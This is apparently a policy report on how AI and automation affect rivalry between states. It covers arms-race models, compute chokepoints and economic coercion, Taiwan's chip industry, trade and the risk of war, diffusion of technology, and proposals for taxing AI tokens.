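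They compare cases where neither state knows even its own capability, where each knows only its own, and where each knows both. The first is never more dangerous than the second, because a state that doesn't know whether cutting corners would help is reluctant to do it.

Making everything public shows the states how far apart they are. If the gap is large, the one behind has little to gain from rushing and the one ahead can be careful. If it is small, both take fewer precautions. For example, if the slightest lead guarantees victory and hostility is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the leader takes every precaution when the gap in capability is 0.9 or more, but when the gap is 0.09, the chance of disaster if the leader wins is 90 percent.

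Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness, or how much a performance lead raises the chance of winning. In the main example, where capability runs from 0 to 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 percent chance of winning. Beyond that, secrecy is safer. So openness helps early on, when luck matters a lot, and can hurt near the end of a close race.

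Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the United States would give up the race. But he didn't show the missiles, the US Air Force privately believed it was far behind, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, publicly proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States sped up its space programme in response. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival raced to match it. These cases fit the model well, but the researchers picked them to illustrate it, so they aren't much of a test.

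Automation is easier to observe than a weapons programme because growth, exports and layoffs appear in statistics. The capabilities of a rival's newest AI are harder to observe, so governments may know how their economies compare and still misjudge who is about to pull ahead.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of a related model, suggests that followers are often cautious. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

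### Do governments have these payoffs, and do they know them?

The most questionable number in the automation table is the 0 for a country that restrains itself alone. Country B in the earlier example protected its jobs, and its economy still grew by about half in twenty years. If such a country is also safe from invasion, falling behind might be worth, say, 1.8. With c = 0.5, following the rival is worth only 1.5, so the country has no reason to follow. Jervis similarly argues that, in security generally, states that can withstand losing a round can wait and see what the other side does.

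The assumed domestic cost may also be too high. Automation, unlike weapons, can make money, so a government that expects a boom may see c as negative. If c is below −1, both governments prefer the world in which both automate, so the race is no longer one that neither wants. Some governments' behaviour fits this. TRAILS's *AI-Enabled Manufacturing Will Change How, When and Where Goods Are Made* lists Japan, Germany and South Korea among the countries with programmes to encourage automated factories. Each programme makes sense for the country that runs it, but together they could produce more goods than people want to buy. These governments may regret the result even though they never wanted to hold back.

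Sytsma's argument in *Managing AI's Economic Future* (2025) is closer to the security dilemma. He warns that competition, particularly between the United States and China, may spread AI through the economy before governments have a coherent policy. They would then be racing without knowing the value of c.

The table also treats the choice as a single event, but countries automate one industry at a time, so a government can watch its rival and respond. If both face the same choice every year, and each would automate for good once the other did, restraint can last even with c = 0, as long as both value next year at least half as much as this year. Jervis thought wars would be much more common if states couldn't break large bargains into small steps like this. Restraint breaks down if a one-year head start is enough to decide the race.

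Finally, a government may be wrong about what its rival wants. The security dilemma describes two states that are both satisfied with what they have. If one state instead wants to dominate the other, reassurance can make things worse. Jervis's example is Britain in the 1930s, which treated Hitler as a leader with limited grievances, partly because it had learned from the First World War to avoid needless conflict.

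Races can also outlast the fear that started them. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the American project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

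## The view that control of computing power is an instrument of coercion

A government that leads in AI can threaten to stop supplying rivals that depend on it for chips or data centres unless they do what it wants. It may then have no need to fight or outpace them. Scholars call the use of trade, finance or technology to change another state's behaviour economic statecraft. On this view, automation policy matters to conflict largely because it affects which countries depend on others.

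### Dependence as power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman sought to explain how Nazi Germany had used trade to put pressure on its smaller neighbours. Both sides gain from trade, but one may need it far more than the other. Suppose a country with an output of 1,000 and another with an output of 50 each sell the other goods worth 10 a year. If the trade stops, the large country loses a market worth 1 percent of its output and the small one a market worth 20 percent, so the large country can make demands.

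In *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, the economist Eichengreen identifies two mechanisms in Hirschman's argument. The "influence effect" is the power to threaten a partner that needs the trade more. The "supply effect" is the use of trade to stockpile goods and favour reliable partners, which makes a state harder to threaten. Eichengreen expects countries subject to the influence effect to respond with the supply effect.

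Many later scholars thought economic pressure rarely worked. Baldwin (1985) challenged them in *Economic Statecraft*. As *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) summarises his argument, a measure should be compared with the alternatives and with what would have happened without it, because targets almost never comply in full. An export ban that leaves a rival's policy unchanged may still be justified if it slowed the rival's military buildup and the alternative was war.

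### Hubs

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) moved the argument from pairs of countries to networks. Firms looking for efficiency tend to send their business through a few hubs, and once a hub is established, newcomers have good reason to join it too. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks, was founded only to replace the telex, but it grew from about 500 users in 1977 to some 11,000 by 2016.

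A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which a few people could observe everyone else. The state can also shut others out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. The US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

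To use a hub for coercion, a state needs the hub on its territory and also laws and agencies that can compel the firms running it. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could obtain data from its internet companies but lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut off whole countries. If the hubs are spread over several countries, those countries have to agree.

Compute can work as a hub in both ways, particularly when customers rent it. A company that sells a chip may never learn what the buyer does with it. If it rents out the same chip in its own data centre, it knows who the customer is and how much computing they use, and it can end the service the same day.

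### Who controls each stage

To make an AI chip, a company designs it with specialised software, and a factory then prints the circuits onto silicon with light. A further step, advanced packaging, joins the finished chip to fast memory. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared these stages using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which Hirschman introduced in 1945:

HHI = 10,000 × (the sum of the squared market shares)

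A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. American regulators treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Stage | Who leads | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | Three firms, mostly American, with 74% | 2,030 |
| AI chips | Nvidia (United States), about 86% | Not given |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | 10,000 |
| Production of the most advanced logic chips | Factories in Taiwan, 92% | Not given |
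| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) and Micron (United States), 100% together | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan), 90% | 8,100 |
| Cloud computing | Three American firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Rare-earth processing | China, 90% | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 |

Akimitsu takes Taiwan's 92 percent share from a 2021 study. The share may now be lower, because TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona.

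The United States designs the chips but needs Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory. It extends its control by threatening foreign firms in this supply chain. Maggiori (2026) gives the example of ASML, a Dutch company. The United States wants ASML to stop selling to Chinese chipmakers but can't give it orders. Because ASML relies on American suppliers, the United States threatens to invoke the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods that foreigners make with American technology.

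China's strongest leverage is at the other end of the supply chain, in refined minerals. It mines 69 percent of the world's rare earths but processes 90 percent of them. Gallium, which some chips require, has no deposits of its own and is a by-product of aluminium ore. Akimitsu points out that an input like this does its damage through shortages, since a price rise adds to the product's cost only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium were 0.1 percent of a chip's cost, a tenfold price rise would make the chip about 1 percent more expensive, but without any gallium the factory couldn't make it.

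China began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in 2024. According to Eichengreen, China also responded to President Trump's tariffs and export controls with its own controls on critical minerals, before the two governments agreed a truce in late 2025. He thinks the retaliation could easily have escalated out of control.

China's position comes from its refineries rather than its geology, so other countries could build refineries too, but they have been slow to do so. The United States, Japan and the European Union began looking for other suppliers after 2010, when China's rare-earth exports to Japan fell during a territorial dispute, but China's share of processing was still 90 percent in 2024. Researchers still disagree about whether Beijing intended the drop in exports as coercion.

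### How much a state can demand

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, ask how much a dominant state can demand by making such a threat. The target complies only if that leaves it at least as well off as refusing and being punished, a condition economists call the participation constraint. The dominant state can therefore demand no more than the target would lose from the punishment.

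Suppose a country gets AI computing power from abroad that is worth 10 a year to it. If it refuses the supplier's demands it loses access, but it can build a substitute worth 7 a year after a one-off outlay of 12. Over ten years, without discounting:

Complying: 10 × 10 = 100, minus whatever the supplier demands

Refusing: 10 × 7 − 12 = 58

The gap is 42, so the supplier can demand up to 4.2 a year. It might take this as money or as a concession that hurts the country by the same amount, such as dropping a tax on the supplier's companies or refusing to trade with the supplier's rival.

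The limit depends on how good the substitute is and how soon it is ready.

| The target's alternative | Value of refusing, over ten years | Most the supplier can demand per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| A substitute that takes three years to build | 7 × 7 − 12 = 37 | 6.3 |
| A substitute it can build at once | 58 | 4.2 |
| A substitute it has already built | 70 | 3 |
| The same, improved until it is worth 9 a year | 90 | 1 |

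Now suppose the substitute takes three years to build and the country is deciding whether to start before anyone has threatened it. If a threat comes and the supplier demands as much as it can, a country that prepared ends up with 70 − 12 = 58 and one that didn't ends up with 37, a difference of 21. If no threat comes, the country that prepared has wasted 12. Building early is therefore worthwhile once the country puts the chance of a threat above 12/33, or about 36 percent. After one threat, its leaders might put the chance of another at one in five and keep buying. After three, they might put it at one in two and start building, and the supplier's limit then falls permanently from 6.3 to 3.

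Clayton and colleagues find the same effect in their model: firms that expect threats move production home before anyone carries them out. Promises of aid disturb production less, since they don't make refusal any worse. Farrell and Newman give an older example. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless.

A dominant state can demand more by combining threats. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) describes how such a state can punish defiance in one relationship by withdrawing from several. If losing access to dollar payments would cost the country in the example a further 30 over ten years, the supplier could demand 7.2 a year instead of 4.2. An industry is useful for such threats if many buyers use its product, gain a lot from it and can't easily replace it. Advanced chips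 fit this description well.

The target can also benefit. A dominant state can enforce bargains that no court could, and *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) adds that a very large country may find it worthwhile to provide global public goods. But Clayton and colleagues also find that the dominant state distorts trade in its own favour, which leaves the world worse off than under a neutral enforcer.

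The worked example assumes that carrying out the threat costs the supplier nothing and that the target can't retaliate. Both are reasonable for the United States and a small importer, but not for the United States and China. In 2025 Clayton and colleagues listed models with several dominant states among the work economists still had to do.

### Why adversaries concede less

*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) starts from two cases. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, United Nations sanctions cut its output by about half from the pre-war level, but it gave up no Kuwaiti territory. Soon afterwards, the United States refused Israel 10 billion dollars in loan guarantees until it stopped building new settlements in the occupied territories. The United States acted alone and did far less damage, yet the Israeli government that took office in 1992 agreed to a freeze.

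Drezner's explanation is that a target considers future disputes as well as the current one. Conceding to an adversary gives it resources and a reputation for winning, which it will use against the target again, while an ally is less likely to do so. In the worked example, if the target loses another unit in later disputes for every unit it concedes to an adversary, the most the supplier can demand drops from 4.2 a year to 2.1. But a sender is also more willing to sanction an adversary, even at some cost to itself. Drezner therefore expects costly sanctions that achieve little between adversaries, and fewer but more productive threats between allies. Statistical tests in Drezner (1998), *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, supported this.

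The target must also believe that conceding will end the pressure. Suppose the supplier wants a single concession at the start, such as closing a research programme, and the target thinks there is an even chance of losing access anyway. Complying is then worth an average of 79 before subtracting the concession, so the most the target will give up falls from 42 to 21. A government that believes its rival wants to hold it back permanently has little reason to concede anything.

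This view is hard to test, partly because successful threats leave few traces. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions will usually do so before they begin, so looking only at imposed sanctions underestimates how often coercion works.

For AI, this suggests that control of chips gives the United States more influence over its friends than over China. For example, the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China. Restrictions on China itself may make more sense as a way to slow its progress in AI than to change its policies, though that doesn't mean they have slowed it.

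### Why automation raises the stakes

Chips matter to a country today mostly because other products contain them. If AI does a large share of a country's work, losing compute is more like losing part of the workforce. Korinek's formula for an automated economy, Y = A F(K, L + M), gives a rough idea of the damage. Suppose F gives work the usual textbook weight of two-thirds and capital one-third. If AI does 10 percent of the work and stops overnight, output falls by 7 percent. The fall is 37 percent if AI does half the work, and 78 percent if it does 90 percent.

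These figures assume that nobody steps in to do the work. Some people would, but firms that automated their call centres or accounts years earlier would have to find staff who still knew how to run them. The loss would be smaller where employers had used AI to support workers instead of replacing them. Country B, which protected jobs and grew more slowly than country A, is therefore harder to blackmail in this respect, a benefit that doesn't appear in its growth rate.

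How quickly a cutoff hurts a country depends partly on whether it owns its chips. If a supplier bans new chip sales, the chips already in the country keep running for years, so the country mainly loses the ability to add more computing power. If the country rents compute or uses a foreign company's model over the internet, it loses access immediately when the supplier cuts it off. Smaller states without their own AI industries are the most exposed to this kind of cutoff.

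Heavier reliance on AI gives the supplier more to gain from coercion and the customer more reason to prepare a substitute. In the worked example, suppose foreign AI becomes worth 20 a year and the substitute 14, with the outlay still 12. The supplier can now demand 7.2 a year instead of 4.2. If the substitute takes three years to build, preparing becomes worthwhile when the probability of a threat is 22 percent, down from 36.

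### Taiwan

China claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force. Some people argue that the island's chip factories protect it, an idea known as the silicon shield. The factories need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and thousands of experienced engineers, so a war would probably stop production even if the buildings survived. China would suffer because it buys many chips from Taiwan, and the United States has an additional reason to defend the island. In the bargaining model of war, losing chip production raises the share of the benefits that fighting destroys, so it would take a larger shift in power to cause a war.

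The opposing argument is that the factories give China a reason to attack. They would be worth little if captured, for the same reasons that make the shield plausible, but destroying them or cutting them off could be more attractive. If American AI depends on Taiwan's most advanced chips and China already makes do with its own, losing the factories would hurt the United States more. Export controls strengthen this motive, because a country that can't buy the best chips has less to lose when they disappear. In the bargaining model, controls reduce China's losses from war while increasing the shift in power that it fears.

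Drezner notes that the American embargo on Japan contributed to the attack on Pearl Harbor. Japan depended on imported oil, and by late 1941 its leaders were watching their reserves run down. A chip shortage creates no such deadline, because installed chips aren't used up like fuel. But it could cause a similar fear if China's leaders came to believe that the gap in AI was widening every year and would soon be impossible to close.

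China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the chip industry, so chips probably affect the losses and timing of a war more than China's desire for one. Dependence on Taiwan's chip factories is most likely to deter war while both China and the United States can buy from them, and becomes more dangerous when only one can. New factories in Arizona would reduce what China could gain by stopping production in Taiwan, but they would also give the United States less reason to defend the island.

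## The view that trade and slow adoption keep rivalry peaceful

Montesquieu argued in 1748 that trade naturally leads to peace, because when two nations trade, one has an interest in buying and the other in selling. The modern argument is that war usually interrupts trade, so a country that trades heavily with its rival has more to lose by attacking it. Optimists about AI often add that new technologies spread through economies slowly, so no country gains power fast enough to frighten its rivals into war.

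### How trade raises the cost of war

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye described a relationship they called complex interdependence, in which companies and ministries in two countries deal with each other directly, military questions don't automatically come before all others, and neither government uses force against the other. Their example was the United States and Canada. They presented it as an ideal type that some pairs of countries come close to but most rivals do not.

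In the bargaining model of war, lost trade adds to d, the share of the benefits that a war destroys. If lost trade raises d from 0.3 to 0.5, the shift in power needed to cause a war rises from 9 to 16 points.

This may be too simple, because a country with more to lose from a war may be pressed harder by its rival. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that trade could therefore raise or lower the risk of war overall. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer also doubt the usual explanation in *Investing in the Peace*. They argue that governments bluff about how much they care about a dispute, but a government that accepts a loss of trade or investment over it shows that it is serious. Economic ties thus let governments prove their resolve without fighting.

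*Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* argues that war does not necessarily end trade between the countries fighting it. Some goods take a long time to turn into military strength, so a government can keep trading them with its enemy if it expects the war to end before they do any harm.

### What the statistics show

Many studies find that pairs of countries that trade more fight less, but some find the opposite. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because countries also trade more when they get on well. Fan, Wo and Xiang (2025), in *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization*, estimate that a one-standard-deviation improvement in two countries' political alignment raises their trade by 20 percent over ten years. Hardwick (2025), in *Trade, Political Distance and the World Trade Organization*, reviews attempts to estimate trade's effect on conflict and conflict's effect on trade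 at the same time. Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny found in 2004 that conflict reduces trade but trade doesn't measurably reduce conflict. In a 2010 reply, Hegre, Oneal and Russett used more data and a different model and found that trade does reduce conflict.

A change in trade that has nothing to do with politics is a better test of whether trade prevents conflict than a simple correlation. *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a study of air transport, which brought some countries much closer together than others. Where cheaper air freight doubled trade between two countries, the chance of armed conflict between them fell by about 30 percent. The researchers got the same result from the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia. However, planes also carry tourists and diplomats, who may help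 to keep the peace.

Trade with the rest of the world may make two countries more likely to fight each other. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, studied conflicts from 1950 to 2000 and found that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded a lot with each other, but more likely if they traded a lot with other countries. A country with many suppliers can more easily do without one. They estimated that thirty years of globalisation had raised the risk of conflict by around 20 percent for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart and had barely changed it for distant ones. Lee and Pyun (2016) studied the same period and concluded that both kinds of trade promote peace, according to their research brief for the Cato Institute. They found that trade between the two countries matters more for neighbours, and trade with the rest of the world matters more for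 countries far apart.

This disagreement matters for decoupling, the deliberate reduction of trade with a rival. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) presents a model in which the damage from a war, the concessions that prevent one and the chance of escalation all depend on how much trade is at risk. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026) applied the model to Ukraine, which reduced its trade with Russia after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. They estimate that this limited the economic damage Ukraine would suffer in a war but made a full-scale war more likely, because a country with less to lose concedes less and talks are more likely to fail.

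Sceptics usually point to 1914, when Europe's great powers went to war despite trading heavily with each other. Gartzke and Lupu (2012) reply in *Trading on Preconceptions* that the war began in Eastern Europe, where economic ties were weak, and that alliances drew in the countries whose ties were strong. Crises among the closely linked powers had generally ended without bloodshed. This supports the claim that trade restrains trading partners, but it also means that trade between the United States and China might not prevent a war that starts over a third party such as Taiwan.

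### Why expected trade matters more

In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Dale Copeland argues that leaders care less about how much their country trades now than about how much they expect it to trade in future. He gives a numerical example in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), a roundtable on the book. Two countries, X and Y, each have an output of 100 without trade. Trade raises Y's output to 110, and Y's firms specialise. If X then cuts Y off, Y's output falls to 85, because much of what its firms built was for that trade. Y's dependence is the difference between the two outputs, 25. Trade raises X's output to 107, and losing that trade would lower it to 95, so X's dependence is only 12.

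Suppose Y's leaders think trade will continue with probability q, which makes peace worth 85 + 25q to them. If seizing the markets or materials they need would leave them with 95 on average, after the costs of fighting, they prefer peace when q is above 0.4. Peace is worth 107.5 to them if q is 0.9 and 90 if q is 0.2. Y's output today is 110 either way, so an observer couldn't tell from current trade figures in which case Y was close to war.

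Copeland's main example is Japan. In 1941 its leaders thought that the economy might eventually recover from the American oil embargo, but that the United States and the Soviet Union would pull ahead in the meantime. Japan tried three rounds of negotiations and moved decisively toward war only in late November, once it was clear that President Roosevelt wouldn't relent.

The political scientist Patrick Shea objects that if expectations are what count, Japan should have attacked before its trade collapsed. Copeland answers that nobody foresaw the collapse of the 1930s and that governments try to restore trade before they fight for it. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a war before a cutoff and a war after one would both fit. A more serious objection, from Benjamin Fordham, is that Copeland's 40 cases are all crises or wars. They leave out peaceful periods,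 such as the decades after 1896 between Britain and the United States, so they can't show how often gloomy expectations lead to no conflict. Fordham also thinks Copeland has in fact improved the liberal argument, which was always about the future cost of losing trade.

If Copeland is right, a ban on one type of chip can be dangerous even if it stops very little trade, because the buyer may conclude that more bans will follow. A government that wants to restrict a technology could lower the risk by stating credibly what it will keep selling. Trade rules may help in the same way. Hardwick finds that politically distant countries trade a wider range of products when they belong to the World Trade Organization or its predecessor, and that this effect was strongest between 1995 and 2008.

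### Why technology may shift power slowly

Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that countries rise by spreading new general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through their whole economy, which takes decades. These technologies keep improving and have uses in most industries. The rival theory holds that a country rises by dominating a few new industries before anyone else can enter them.

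*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews Ding's historical cases. In the First Industrial Revolution, Britain had many mechanical engineers, some of whom learned their trade at evening lectures, and machinery spread through many of its industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States overtook Britain by using machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. In the 1980s, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. But American companies put computers to wider use, and US productivity rose quickly in the 1990s.

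The Japanese case is the most useful because the two theories predicted different results. David Kang objects that Japan was always too small to catch up. Ding replies that by the early 1990s Japan's economy had reached 71 percent of the size of America's, a larger share than China's roughly 65 percent today.

Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI because it has a broader base of people with the necessary engineering skills. If he is right, a country gains less from owning the best model than from having many hospitals, factories and offices that can use a good one. He thinks American policymakers worry too much about cutting-edge inventions leaking to China, and that keeping out Chinese students would shrink the American pool of AI engineers.

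The theory is about economic leadership rather than war, but it is relevant to the bargaining model, where the speed of a shift matters as much as its size. If AI made one of two equal economies 50 percent larger than the other, its share of their combined output would rise from 50 to 60 percent, a shift of 10 points. In a single year, that shift would pass the 9-point threshold for war. Over 25 years it would average 0.4 points a year, and the two governments could adjust their bargains as they went.

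Slow change can still be dangerous. Before 1914, German generals came to fear Russia even though it was gaining on Germany over years rather than weeks.

AI may also spread faster than electricity did. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers quickly and so might drive its own diffusion. Earlier technologies spread only as people learned to use them, but an AI system that writes software can supply some of the skills that Ding considers scarce. The delay would then depend more on how quickly countries could build data centres and robots, and on whether laws and managers let firms reorganise. Daniel Drezner criticises Ding's theory for leaving out politics. Some people lose from diffusion, and a government that protects their jobs may slow it down.

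### If machines replace cheap labour

The trade argument depends on countries continuing to need each other. Much trade exists because wages are low in some countries, and automation could remove this reason. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops*, an opinion essay, points out that textiles, which need a lot of labour and fairly simple machines, were the starting point for almost every country that has grown rich since Britain did. If robots can make clothes more cheaply than the poorest workers, rich countries will have no reason to buy clothes from poor ones. Countries that sell call-centre work or routine programming could lose customers in the same way, perhaps sooner, since software can do such work without a robot.

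Suppose a shirt takes an hour to sew, and ignore the cost of cloth. The hourly wage is 20 dollars in a rich country and 2 dollars in a poor one, and shipping costs 1 dollar. The rich country saves 17 dollars by importing a shirt for 3 instead of sewing it at home for 20. If a robot can sew the shirt at home for 5 dollars, importing saves only 2. The rich country may still import the same number of shirts at the same price, but it now has much less to lose if the trade stops. If the robot's cost falls to 2.50, the poor country can keep selling shirts only if its workers accept 1.50 an hour.

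The standard reply is comparative advantage. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can gain from trade even if one makes everything more efficiently, because each can specialise in what it does relatively well. Robots and compute that sew shirts can't do something more valuable at the same time, so a rich country may still prefer to import its shirts. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee good wages. If workers in the exporting country can earn 1.75 an hour farming, they won't sew for 1.50, and the exports end. The argument also weakens as machines become more plentiful, because the rich country then gives up very little by using a few of them to make shirts.

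Poor countries could sell raw materials instead, and demand for some would probably rise, since data centres and robots need a lot of metal. But The Argument warns that mining may need few workers, so the income would go to whoever controls the government. Rich countries would then have a reason to keep trading, but they would depend on these materials as Japan depended on oil. Whether that leads to peace depends on whether the buyers trust the supply to continue.

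People may also go on paying for human company and care. Yoga classes have survived workout videos, as The Argument notes, but people don't generally buy socks to feel connected to whoever made them. Most personal services require the worker and customer to be in the same place, so a poor country could sell them mainly through tourism or by sending workers abroad. The Argument expects rich countries to want fewer immigrants once they need less labour.

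The most hopeful reply is that cheap AI could give poor countries expert advice and better schools, and let them build industries that serve their own consumers. This could raise living standards a lot, but it wouldn't give rich countries any more reason to keep the peace with poor ones.

Trade between countries at similar levels of wealth should last longer than trade based on wage differences. Germany and France sell each other cars because buyers like variety, and Martin and colleagues model this kind of trade. Automation would probably weaken ties between rich and poor countries first. Its effect on ties between the United States and China depends on how much of their trade is still due to lower Chinese wages.

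### What weakening ties would look like

A fall in imports from low-wage countries wouldn't by itself show that automation was weakening trade ties, because politics or a cheaper competitor could also reduce imports, though in a different pattern.

| | Automation | Political split | Cheaper competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where production goes | To the importing country | Home or to friendly countries | To another low-wage country |
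| Who loses sales | Friends and rivals alike | Mainly rivals | The previous supplier |
| Which goods | Those that machines have recently learned to make | Those under tariffs or security rules | Those the competitor makes well |

The clearest sign that automation is reducing trade would be rich countries making more of their own clothes and buying less office work from abroad, even from friendly suppliers and without new tariffs, while wages in the exporting industries fell. Hardwick cites research by Gopinath and colleagues showing that since 2022 countries aligned with the United States and those aligned with China have traded relatively less with each other. That pattern fits a political split better than it fits automation, and the change is still small.

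Trade volumes may also react late. In the shirt example, the rich country's potential loss fell from 17 dollars a shirt to 2 before imports changed. Comparing the price of imported goods with the cost of making them at home by machine would give an earlier warning. If that gap closed across many industries, a government would have less to lose from a war even while trade volumes remained high.

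## Do different automation policies themselves cause trade conflict?

The United States raised tariffs repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, while governments were starting to argue about what AI would do to jobs and tax revenue. The timing alone doesn't show that the two are connected. For automation policy to have caused these trade disputes, countries must have adopted different policies, and some of those policies must hurt people abroad.

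### What governments have enacted

The US tax system favours automation. Ramzanali (2026) reports in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a Vanderbilt University paper, that about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour and that the law taxes capital more lightly. A company can therefore often cut its tax bill by replacing an employee with software. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received 75 billion dollars in federal tax breaks in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic pay no federal corporate income tax because they don't make a profit.

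Most American alternatives are still proposals. Ramzanali's 34 options include a tax on windfall profits, a charge on layoffs and public ownership of AI companies. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a robot tax on companies that replace workers with machines. A month later, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a much milder bill that would make companies report layoffs caused by AI. The federal government did take a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, but it did so to support American chip production, not to share out the income from automation.

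China also wants companies to adopt AI quickly, but its courts have made some dismissals harder. *China is planning for AI's job shock. America isn't*, an opinion column in The Straits Times, reports that judges in Hangzhou and Beijing sided with laid-off technology workers and held that introducing AI doesn't justify firing people. The government has also reportedly warned technology companies not to cut jobs as they adopt AI. The labour ministry promised further measures, such as more help for graduates, but hadn't published them when the column appeared. Court rulings in China don't generally bind other courts, so each dismissed worker may have to sue. The column argues that the government is trying to gain time rather than slow AI down.

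The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats software that selects, monitors or dismisses workers as high-risk and places extra requirements on the software's makers and users. It doesn't limit how many jobs a company may automate. Several member states also have a digital services tax on the local revenue of large online companies, wherever they are based.

| | Enacted or in effect | Proposed or promised |
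|---|---|---|
| United States | Lighter taxes on capital than on labour, tax breaks for AI investment | Robot, token and windfall taxes, public ownership of AI companies |
| China | Court rulings for some dismissed workers, state support for robotics and other industries | Employment measures from the labour ministry |
| European Union | The AI Act, digital services taxes in France, Italy, Spain and Austria | A 3 percent digital services tax across the EU |

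None of the three has a national tax on automation. The fast, state-directed and protective policies described at the start of the report are recognisable in the table, but they differ more in the right-hand column than in the left.

Proposals may become laws if automation reduces the income that governments can tax. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for a tax on AI use and quote a formula by Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the largest share of national output that a government can raise by taxing labour:

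(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as the tax on it rises. With ε at 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of output if capital receives 40 percent of income, 26 percent if capital receives 70 percent, and less than 10 percent if capital receives 90 percent.

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes such taxes, replies that growth enlarges the tax base even while labour's share of it shrinks. It calculates that labour's share, now about 57 percent, would have to fall by 5 points in one year before revenue declined, and that it has fallen by only about 0.1 percent a year over the past 73 years. These figures are a good reason to doubt that the tax base is about to collapse, but a poor guide to an economy in which machines can do nearly everything. For now, governments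 that want to tax AI are mostly preparing for a loss of revenue they expect.

### Taxing AI where people use it

Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and their providers usually charge by the token. Irwin and colleagues define a token tax as a surcharge on model use at the point of sale. At a rate of 10 percent, the provider owes the government 10 cents on a 1 dollar bill. The provider can't avoid the tax by reporting its profits in a low-tax country, because the tax depends on where customers use the model. This makes the tax attractive to countries that use AI but don't produce it, and it is also why a foreign government might object.

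Suppose a country's residents spend $1 billion a year on AI services, $900 million of it with foreign providers. A 10 percent token tax raises $100 million. If providers pass on 70 percent of the tax through higher prices, customers pay $70 million, foreign providers pay $27 million and domestic providers pay $3 million. Foreign providers pay nine times as much as domestic ones even though the tax treats them alike, but residents still pay most of it.

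Existing digital services taxes follow this pattern. Townhall's *Brussels' Spending Ambitions Are No Excuse to Tax American Innovation* (2026), an opinion column by an opponent of such taxes, reports that after Britain introduced a 2 percent tax in 2020, Amazon raised its fees for British sellers and Google added a 2 percent surcharge to advertising shown in Britain. It also notes that these taxes fall on revenue rather than profit. A company that keeps 5 percent of its revenue as profit would lose 60 percent of that profit to a 3 percent tax, and a company making a loss would still owe the tax.

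Digital services taxes usually have a size threshold, which makes them easier to challenge as discriminatory than a token tax without one. The EU-wide version under discussion would apply to companies with more than 750 million euros in worldwide revenue and at least 50 million in relevant EU revenue. Most companies above those thresholds are American. In 2021 the US trade representative found that the taxes in Austria, Spain and Britain discriminated against American companies. But largely the same companies would pay a token tax, even if it had no threshold.

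Irwin and colleagues' version of a token tax would exempt businesses that use AI to produce something else, so a firm that replaced its accountants with AI agents might pay nothing. The tax would then raise money but do little to slow automation. Customers who run a free model on their own machines would also avoid the tax because they never buy tokens, which Irwin and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, the tax would steer customers toward free models and away from the mostly American companies that sell access to their models.

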